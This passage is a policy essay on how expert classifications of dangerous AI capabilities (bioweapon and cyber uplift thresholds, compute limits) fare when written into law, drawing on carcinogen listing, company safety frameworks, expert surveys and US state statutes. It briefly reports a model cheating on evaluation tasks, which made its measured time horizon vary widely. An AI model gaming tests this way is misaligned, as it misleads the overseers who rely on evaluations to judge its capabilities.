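# Whether technical risk classifications of AI capabilities survive political negotiation of binding rules

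## What is a technical risk classification, and what would count as its survival?

In a technical risk classification, experts sort systems, substances or species by stated criteria of danger. Toxicologists sort chemicals by whether they cause cancer. Pharmacologists sort drugs by how readily people come to abuse them. AI companies and government institutes have begun to sort AI models by what a model could help someone do, such as make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These classifications don't bind anyone by themselves. A class becomes a binding category when a legislature or a conference of states writes it into law and attaches duties to it, such as a licence requirement, a warning label or an export ban.

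After experts classify risks, negotiators decide the binding categories. The negotiators care about things the experts did not assess, such as trade, sovereignty and the cost of compliance, so a binding category may differ from the one the experts proposed. Survival is the degree to which the binding category preserves the experts' classification. Negotiations of this kind have covered AI for only a few years, but they have covered drugs, weapons chemicals, pollutants, pesticides and wildlife for decades, which makes those fields the natural comparison.

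### From evidence to legal duty

Four steps lead from the laboratory to the law: evidence of a hazard, a criterion, a category and a legal consequence. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), takes the first three steps under published rules. For each volume of its Monographs it brings a working group of scientists together for about eight days. They review studies of cancer in people, studies of cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanistic evidence, meaning evidence about how an agent might produce a tumour. The rulebook of IARC (2019) then fixes what it takes to enter each group:

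- Group 1, carcinogenic to humans: sufficient evidence in people. Sufficient evidence in animals can also do, if strong evidence from exposed people shows that the agent has the key characteristics of carcinogens.
- Group 2A, probably carcinogenic: generally at least two of three findings (limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence), at least one of them from exposed people or human cells or tissues.
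- Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic: generally just one of those three findings.
- Group 3, not classifiable: nearly everything else. A place in Group 3 is no certificate of safety, and often means that nobody has done the research.

Since 1971, IARC has evaluated more than 1,040 agents and found sufficient evidence of cancer in humans for almost 130 of them, according to The Cancer Atlas' *Human Carcinogens*.

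IARC's rules exclude any recommendation on regulation or legislation. California adds a fourth step through Proposition 65, a 1986 state law that requires a public list of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. One of the four routes onto the list starts from IARC's findings, according to *How chemicals are added to the Proposition 65 list* by OEHHA, the state agency in charge. With some exceptions, a business that exposes people to a listed chemical must warn them.

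Even when a scientific classification feeds into law almost automatically, the legal boundary can differ from the scientific one. When the agency proposed to list styrene and vinyl acetate, both in Group 2B, a plaintiff sued. In *Styrene v. Ofc. of Environ. Health Hazard*, on Justia, the court reasoned that an agent can enter Group 2B on less than sufficient evidence in either humans or animals. Group 2B membership alone may therefore not meet the statute's standard of "known" to cause cancer.

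### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely the harm is. Risk, as used here, is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical uses of the word. IARC's groups concern only hazard, and rank the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer. Processed meat is in Group 1 and red meat in Group 2A because, as WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) explains, the evidence is convincing for processed meat but still limited for red meat. Tobacco is also in Group 1, although smoking is far more dangerous than eating bacon, as Science Media Centre Spain's *Eating bacon causes cancer, according to the WHO* points out.

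Aspartame, the sweetener in many diet drinks, has had both kinds of assessment. In July 2023 IARC put it in Group 2B. The same day JECFA, a joint expert committee of WHO and the UN's food agency, reaffirmed the acceptable daily intake of 40 mg per kilogram of body weight, or 2,800 mg for a person of 70 kg. IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) reports both results. They are compatible because IARC assessed whether aspartame can cause cancer, while JECFA assessed how much of it a person can safely consume.

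IARC has a decent reason to name hazards even where the risk looks low, since many people may be exposed at low levels and in many populations nobody has measured the exposure. But a legislature that applied the same strict rules to everything in Group 1 would regulate ham the same way as cigarettes, even though it followed the experts' list exactly.

Capability thresholds for AI, levels of ability above which a developer must add safeguards, lie somewhere between the two ideas. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) treat a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy (a measurable stand-in) for risk, which also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. They observed that companies setting such thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave less thought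 to how likely that was.

### The value judgement inside every threshold

Even after experts have measured everything they can, someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough and how much risk is acceptable, because neither follows from the measurements.

The classic argument comes from the philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very confident before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but could be much less confident before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

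Philosophers still dispute this. Henschen's *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* defends two old objections. Jeffrey argued that the scientist's real task is to assign probabilities and leave others to accept or reject hypotheses. Levi argued that value judgements enter decisions about how to act but need not enter decisions about what to believe. Rudner's answer to the first objection is that announcing a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. The dispute matters less for law than for science, because putting a substance on a binding list is an action, and Levi accepts that decisions about how to act involve value judgements.

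Policy decisions can also require a different strength of evidence than scientific publications do. Scientists mainly try to avoid false positives, or reports of effects that do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a possible serious defect in an aircraft engine, where almost everyone would rather delay a sound plane than fly a faulty one. Similarly, a government may have good reason to restrict a chemical based on evidence too weak to include in a textbook. Departures from expert advice can make rules stricter as well as looser.

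Expressing a risk threshold as a number makes the value judgement harder to see but doesn't remove it. Under Proposition 65, a business need not warn about a carcinogen if exposure causes no more than one excess cancer per 100,000 people over a 70-year lifetime (quoted in SMCCD's *What is Proposition 65?*, a Californian college district's guide). Toxicologists can estimate the dose that corresponds to one in 100,000, but toxicology can't determine whether the threshold should be one in 100,000 or one in a million. Safety regulators' thresholds can differ by a factor of 100,000. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the accepted yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people runs from 10⁻⁶ (British rules for transporting dangerous substances) down to 10⁻¹¹ (Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels). Some of the gap may reflect the different activities, but engineering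 evidence is unlikely to explain all of it. Risks with the same expected harm also need not be equally acceptable. Hansson notes in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that it matters to most people whether someone trying to make a fortune endangers themselves or somebody else.

A government that departs from expert advice has not necessarily made an error. It may accept the experts' estimate and tolerate more risk for the sake of some benefit, which is its choice to make. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk. But disputing the estimate because of the cost of a rule is an error, since that cost is not evidence about the danger. The two cases can be difficult to tell apart, because governments seldom announce how many deaths they will accept, and experts often propose thresholds without stating the values behind them. The OECD's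 *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a workshop at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, records a warning that putting a threshold into numbers can conceal how far it rests on value judgements. Survival is therefore best treated as a description rather than a mark of success, since a classification can survive and still make bad law.

### Four tests of survival

Four questions compare a binding category with the classification behind it.

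1. Boundary: does the category include the same items?
2. Criterion: does the law use the same test to decide what belongs?
3. Consequence: do the duties match the danger that the experts assessed?
4. Revision: can experts update the category when the evidence changes?

An invented example shows why one question would not be enough. An expert panel wants to identify AI models that give real help with biological weapons. It designs a trial in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work, half of them with the model and half with only the internet. A model belongs in the category if its group succeeds at least ten percentage points more often than the internet-only group, a threshold that is the panel's own value judgement. Developers of models in the category must protect them against theft and may not release them until outside testers have confirmed that the safeguards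 work. The panel can revise the trial every year.

Negotiators find the trial slow, expensive and open to dispute. They replace it with a compute threshold, so the treaty covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of training computation. They exempt models released for scientific research. Developers must notify a ministry and publish a summary of their precautions, and the threshold can change only if every party agrees.

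Suppose four of ten models would meet the panel's test. Six of the ten exceed the compute figure, including three of the panel's four. The fourth is a small model that its developer trained on biological data. The research exemption then releases one of the three dangerous models above the figure, so the treaty covers two dangerous models and three harmless ones. The boundary has largely failed because half of the dangerous models are outside the treaty, even though the treaty looks stricter by count, with five models to the panel's four.

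The criterion has not survived, because nobody tests for help with weapons any more. The consequence does not match the risk, since notifying a ministry is too weak a requirement for the two dangerous models and an unnecessary one for the three harmless ones. As for revision, the panel used to set the test and now only writes letters about it.

A treaty can use a compute figure without weakening the criterion this much. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk but recommend it as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. If the treaty had used 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which developers must run the panel's trial, the criterion would have survived for every model above that threshold, and only the small biological model would have gone unexamined. *AI risk thresholds*, which the think tank CFG wrote to advise governments before the Paris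 summit, also proposed interim thresholds that combine a limit on training compute with capabilities such as help with bio-synthesis.

### How negotiations end

Negotiations over a classification tend to end in one of six ways. Governments may adopt the category more or less whole, adopt it after a delay, exempt a use it would otherwise restrict, replace its criterion with a proxy, delete an item or a whole class, or reach no agreement, which leaves the classification as advice. Real outcomes mix these, as the invented treaty mixed a proxy with an exemption. None of the four tests measures delay, so the dates need separate attention, because a list adopted ten years late can still match the experts' list exactly.

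The outcome of a negotiation depends heavily on the decision rule. Under a consensus rule, any state can block a decision by objecting, so the most reluctant government has great influence over the text. Majority voting, often with a higher threshold such as two thirds, lets states add items to a list over objections. States use it to place drugs under international control, for example. An outvoted state may still be able to enter a reservation, a formal declaration that it will not be bound by a listing or provision.

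Suppose twenty states consider listing a chemical that only two of them manufacture. Either manufacturer can block the listing if the treaty requires consensus, but under a two-thirds rule it passes by eighteen votes to two. If the treaty allows reservations and both manufacturers enter one, the list keeps the experts' entry word for word, but neither manufacturer has any duty under it. Even when a listing passes all four tests on paper, it is still necessary to check which states it binds.

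### What acceptance rates can hide

A high rate of governments adopting expert recommendations is little evidence of survival until the uncontested cases are separated out. Suppose a committee makes 100 recommendations and governments adopt 94. If 90 of the 100 concerned substances in which no government had a stake, and governments adopted only four of the other ten, then the adoption rate was 94% overall but 40% where there was something to negotiate about.

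Experts who advise governments for years learn what governments will refuse and may stop proposing it, which is harder to correct for. If the committee had dropped the six proposals that failed, governments would have adopted 94 out of 94, but the same six substances would still be off the list. Koessler and colleagues describe a related pressure on AI companies. When a risk estimate decides whether a product may go ahead, the company has an incentive to produce a low one, and the process is subjective enough to let it. It is partly a guess whether committees with no money at stake behave similarly.

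Some procedures make anticipation less likely. IARC's working group members serve as individual scientists and represent no government or company, and its rules forbid observers and outsiders from lobbying them. Its criteria are public, so an outsider can check whether an agent's group fits the evidence. These rules protect the evaluation better than they protect the choice of which agents to evaluate. IARC makes that choice by considering the available research and current public health priorities, and an agent that nobody reviews never enters an acceptance rate. Where a committee has no written criterion, or keeps its early drafts confidential, outsiders have little chance of detecting anticipation. Experts who expect governments to bargain them down may also ask for more than they think necessary, and an outcome that looks like a defeat for the science may then be close to what they wanted.

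## How do experts classify dangerous AI capabilities, and how far do they agree?

The most detailed classifications of AI capabilities come from the companies that build the models. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they promise to add when a model reaches those capabilities. AI has no equivalent of IARC, where scientists with no product at stake classify possible carcinogens under published rules. Outside researchers have, however, surveyed experts about such capability thresholds and tried to turn the companies' wording into numbers.

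### The Seoul commitments

Safety frameworks became standard practice through the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Some frameworks are slightly older. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates Anthropic's first framework to September 2023 (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*) and Google DeepMind's to 17 May 2024, a few days before the summit (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*).

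The commitments did not specify where the thresholds should lie, so each company set its own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve published policies. Despite the promise to set thresholds, only nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds. Eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

### Three descriptions of the same danger

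Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. Roughly, CB-1 concerns help for people with little training, and CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons. OpenAI also has two levels, High and Critical, which it applies to several kinds of danger. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm".

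Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimal set of capabilities it would need to do so. In April 2026, the company added a lower "tracked" level in some domains for harm that is significant but not severe.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set the companies' wording side by side. Biology and chemistry is the domain where the three come closest:

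| | Anthropic, CB-1 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | people "with basic technical backgrounds" | "novice" actors | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| How much help | "significantly help" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Towards what | weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "known biological or chemical threats" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
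| Compared with | no baseline in the wording | the tools available in 2021 | a world without generative AI |
| Next level up | CB-2: the model can stand in for world-leading specialists on novel weapons | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle alone | none |

(CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The CB-2 wording is that of version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, as ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* summarises it.)

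All three companies worry about a model that helps someone with little expertise make an existing type of weapon. But OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm, so applying it also means estimating how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. OpenAI is closer to classifying a hazard and Google DeepMind to classifying a risk. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, as Anterola and colleagues point out about the similar wording on cyberattacks.

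The companies have also reached different conclusions about their own models. Anthropic has treated its leading models as past CB-1 since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, provisionally and as a precaution. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High later that year but said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model qualified. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level. Gemini 3 Pro may have been less useful for this purpose, or Google DeepMind's test may be harder to meet. The published wording isn't precise enough to tell.

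The precautionary verdicts put Rudner's argument into practice, since the companies accepted weaker evidence because missing a danger would be so harmful. OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had run more evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many strongly defended systems, without a human directing it step by step.

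A law that copied these categories would have to specify whether a model belongs in a category when tests show it has the capability or when tests fail to rule that out. In August 2026, Astra would have been in the Critical category only under the second rule.

### Disagreement over which dangers belong on the list

The companies agree less about cyberattacks than about weapons. OpenAI has two levels for cyber capabilities, Google DeepMind has one, and Anthropic had none when Anterola and colleagues compared the frameworks in July 2026. Anthropic described a possible cyber threshold in an earlier version of its policy but called the details "not clear at present", and it dropped the category in version 3.0.

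This made a practical difference in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. No earlier model had completed it. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, including a restricted-access programme. Anterola and colleagues judged that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but it triggered no protocol under Anthropic's policy because that policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still take precautions without a written rule, but a legislator who had adopted its list that April would have left out Mythos Preview, the more capable of the two models.

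Google DeepMind and OpenAI also treat manipulation differently. Google DeepMind has an exploratory critical level for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, through its rules on model behaviour and product use.

### Should a threshold measure capability or risk?

Koessler and colleagues argue that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, which companies mostly haven't set. A risk threshold defines how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the yearly likelihood of a certain kind of attack by more than a given amount. People object to a capability because of the harm it may lead to, so without a risk threshold there is no principled reason to set the capability threshold at one level rather than another.

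The practical difficulty is estimating the risk, because nobody has good data on how many people would attempt an attack. Suppose a government will accept at most one additional successful attack per 1,000 years, and analysts expect 50 attempts a year. The model can then be allowed to raise the chance that each attempt succeeds by no more than 1 in 50,000. If there are 500 attempts a year, the limit is 1 in 500,000. A tenfold error in the number of attempts therefore changes the capability threshold tenfold, even if everyone agrees on the acceptable risk and measures the model perfectly.

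Aviation regulators can use numbers of this kind. The US standard for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight hour. According to the OECD's account of the Paris workshop on thresholds, some participants doubted that AI could have similar numbers yet, because the systems are new, change constantly and serve many purposes, and there are few past incidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair argument for starting the discussion, but it doesn't make up for the missing data.

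Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. Risk thresholds could play a more direct role once risk estimates improve. I think this division of labour is about right, but if a law contains only the capability threshold, the decision about how much risk is acceptable has already been made outside the law, possibly by a company.

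### What 166 experts said

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked a wider group. The team, from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 379 people in autumn 2024: 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The averages for the four main types of threshold were:

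| Type | Defined by | Should exist | A well-supported response when a model exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | computation used in training | 0.28 | further risk assessment (0.97) |
| Capability | what the model can do, together with adequate safeguards | 1.13 | additional safeguards (1.23) |
| Risk | probability and severity of harm | 1.07 | closer scrutiny before release (1.49) |
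| Red line | capabilities unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.01 | pause until the model is back below the line (1.27) |

Respondents widely agreed that compute should not determine by itself whether a system poses unacceptable risk (1.20). Of all the statements in the survey, they were most divided on whether to use compute for some thresholds. They wanted risk estimates to inform decisions about release (1.22) but were neutral on a strict rule against releasing a system above the risk threshold (0.00), mainly because they considered the estimates unreliable.

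Respondents agreed most strongly with general principles that are easy to accept, such as that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, and there was no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold.

Respondents from companies also differed from the rest. On average, they leaned slightly against using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else favoured it (0.79). They were less keen on notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so these averages may rest on two dozen people, and company staff may know more about how the tests work. Still, the experts already showed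 some of the division one expects between governments and industry in a negotiation.

### Attempts to put numbers on the thresholds

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive minimum thresholds that would apply to every company. For misuse, they start from the expected harm that AI adds. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. They adjust the result for how the company releases the model, since anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights.

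For cyberattacks, they estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add roughly $68 billion of harm a year. Most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the benefits of AI that helps defenders. They firmly claim only that the harm would exceed $1 billion, the property damage figure in California's law on catastrophic AI risk.

The proposed floor does not depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to add safeguards once its model's success rate on the 32-step network attack is above zero, using a fixed testing setup and a limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The limit matters because models get further when they can process more text. To keep a single lucky attempt from triggering the requirement, the lower end of a statistical confidence interval must be above zero. But with the chosen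 method, one success in ten attempts already gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so a single lucky attempt would still be enough. This flaw is easy to fix, for instance by requiring two or three successes, but few negotiators would notice it, even though it could determine whether a company has to add safeguards.

They could not justify any number for biological weapons. An attacker has to get through several stages, from planning to delivery, and the overall chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. If a model doubles the chance of good planning from 40% to 80%, but the remaining stages together succeed once in 1,000 attempts, the overall chance rises only from 0.04% to 0.08%. Existing tests mostly cover the stages that depend on information. The stages that depend on materials and practical skill may decide whether the attack succeeds, but there are no agreed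 AI tests for them.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the wording itself in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. They write that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify a real concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. They also expect the no-AI baseline to disappear, because as more people use AI for ordinary work, it becomes harder to find out what an attacker could have done without it. Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's both require a comparison with that baseline.

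### How uncertain the measurements are

Even if experts agreed on a number, measuring it would still be a problem. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

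The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. If a law set a threshold at 40 hours, the scoring rule alone would determine whether the law covered GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither extreme is obviously right, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model can do it.

In a randomized trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues measured something closer to what the weapons thresholds describe. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks related to work with viruses, using either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and a pooled estimate put its success on a typical task at 1.4 times the internet group's. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62,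 so the models may have slightly reduced people's success or more than doubled it.

The hypothetical panel described earlier, which required an improvement of ten percentage points, would have left these models out of its category. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were treating their own models from the same year as if they had reached the thresholds for helping novices. The two positions are compatible, because the trial found no proof of substantial help and the companies were acting on the possibility of it. A trial of this size also could not detect an increase of 1 in 50,000, which a strict risk threshold might require. The result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026, for which nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial.

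### How settled is the classification before politics begins?

Companies keep changing how they word their thresholds, often as models approach them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it acknowledged that on a literal reading of its CB-2 threshold "many models already" gave significant help towards novel weapons, but argued that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. Version 3.3 of its policy then changed the criterion from helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to being able to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification. OpenAI is rewriting its whole framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approach or cross its thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

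Companies may be revising their thresholds because they have learned how to define them better, or because the old ones had become inconvenient. Outsiders can't easily tell which when the same company writes the threshold, tests the model and revises the wording. Experts who classify chemicals also change their minds, but IARC working groups don't sell the chemicals they classify.

Experts mostly agree on what to worry about in biology and chemistry, and that compute alone does not establish danger. They have not agreed on cyberattacks, the upper tiers or almost any of the numbers. Political negotiation can be blamed for distorting their classification only where they have taken a position. A legislature that chooses a figure for "meaningful" help is filling a gap the experts left, but it would be overruling them if it dropped biological weapons from the list or treated training compute as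 proof of danger.

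## Why do laws count computing power instead of capability, and how do such limits age?

The experts in the OECD survey agreed that training compute should not determine by itself whether an AI system poses unacceptable risk. Yet California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all use compute to decide which models their laws on advanced AI cover, and all four chose the same figure, 10²⁶ operations. (The EU uses 10²⁵.)

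The figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, estimates that GPT-4 needed about a fifth of that. No known model had reached the figure, so nobody could have derived it from tests of dangerous models. The order also set a lower figure, 10²³, for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had borrowed the higher figure.

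### How to estimate training compute

A language model makes its predictions with parameters, numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text cut into tokens. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used the resulting approximation:

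C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Take two dense models, meaning models that use every parameter for every token:

- 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

These are roughly the dimensions of two models that Meta released in 2024, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. Of the thresholds mentioned so far, the smaller model exceeds only the biological one, which doesn't apply to it. The larger model exceeds the EU's threshold but reaches only 38% of the American and Korean threshold of 10²⁶. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed that.

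Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so N is the number of parameters active per token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the total for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model.

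The formula covers the main training run. The American state laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. It is less clear whether these laws count the computation a developer uses to generate training text with a different model.

### Why legislators like the number

*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

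Compute does well on all of these. A developer chooses N and D before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a finished model. Outsiders can also check the figure in more than one way. Meta reported that training its 405-billion-parameter model took 30.84 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip achieved 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, the total is 4.4 × 10²⁵. That is within a fifth of the formula's result, which is close enough for any model that isn't right at the threshold. But METR's measurements of what one model could do differed by a factor of 24 depending on how METR scored cheating.

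Researchers have applied California's compute threshold to AI companies without needing their permission or testing their models. To decide which countries host a developer of frontier models, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, compared published estimates of training compute with the threshold in SB 53. They concluded that Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada were below it.

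Compute is also politically convenient because it is expensive. At the same speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, so no university department would cross that threshold by accident. The findings at the start of SB 53 state that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledge that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require another law.

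### The rules in 2026

California's statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same words to define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. All three reserve the heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

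| Rule | Compute | Other conditions | Legal status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | in force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ | the same | enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | more than 10²⁶ | the same | enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
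| South Korea, AI Basic Act | at least 10²⁶ | state-of-the-art technology and a risk-based test | in force since 22 January 2026 |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | reportedly near 10²⁶ | level of intelligence, nature and scale of application | guidance, not binding |

In California, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report serious incidents. It does not have to write a safety framework or publish its assessments of catastrophic risk. Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford compliance staff, but a weak measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing could train a model with 10²⁷ operations and still have only the lighter duties.

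To count as a foundation model under any of the three laws, a model must also have been trained on a broad data set and designed for general output. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, which took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than 20 times the threshold for biological models in Biden's order, the only threshold designed for this kind of model. The states dropped that threshold. Evo 2 is far below the threshold in the state laws, and would probably fall outside their definition even if it were above it. There is no particular reason to think Evo 2 dangerous, and its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data.

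South Korea's rule is narrower than the compute figure alone suggests. Cooley (2026), a law firm, reports that the science ministry designated systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations as "high-performance AI", whose operators may have to manage risks throughout a system's life. According to ZwillGen, another firm, a model must also meet several other criteria, including the use of state-of-the-art technology. Baker Botts describes a draft notice that likewise combined the compute figure with risk-based criteria. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* reports that the rules took effect with the act. The ministry based its number on overseas rules, particularly the American threshold of 10²⁶. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the resulting law covers only a very limited set of advanced models.

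The Chinese entry deserves the most caution. An opinion article, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), claims that the Chinese framework has a special tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes grading systems by their level of intelligence and the nature and scale of their application, and gives no compute figure. The framework comes from a standards body and the national computer emergency centre, both under China's internet regulator. Ten days after publishing it, the standards body invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks, so a binding number may still follow.

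Most other countries have no equivalent. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Prohibitions cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities.

### What California changed after the veto

California's legislature first passed a bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later.

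As introduced in February 2024, SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The benchmark clause would have kept pace with better training methods, because it would still have covered a model that reached the same performance with less compute. Critics considered it too vague, since a developer might not know in advance how its model would perform. By the time the bill passed, legislators had removed the clause and added a requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train.

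In his veto message, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones in the bill. One might have expected the next bill to drop or supplement the compute threshold. SB 53 kept it, and the main changes were elsewhere:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | more than 10²⁶ operations |
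| Heaviest duties | every developer of a covered model | developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Release of a model | forbidden if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | allowed, with a published transparency report |
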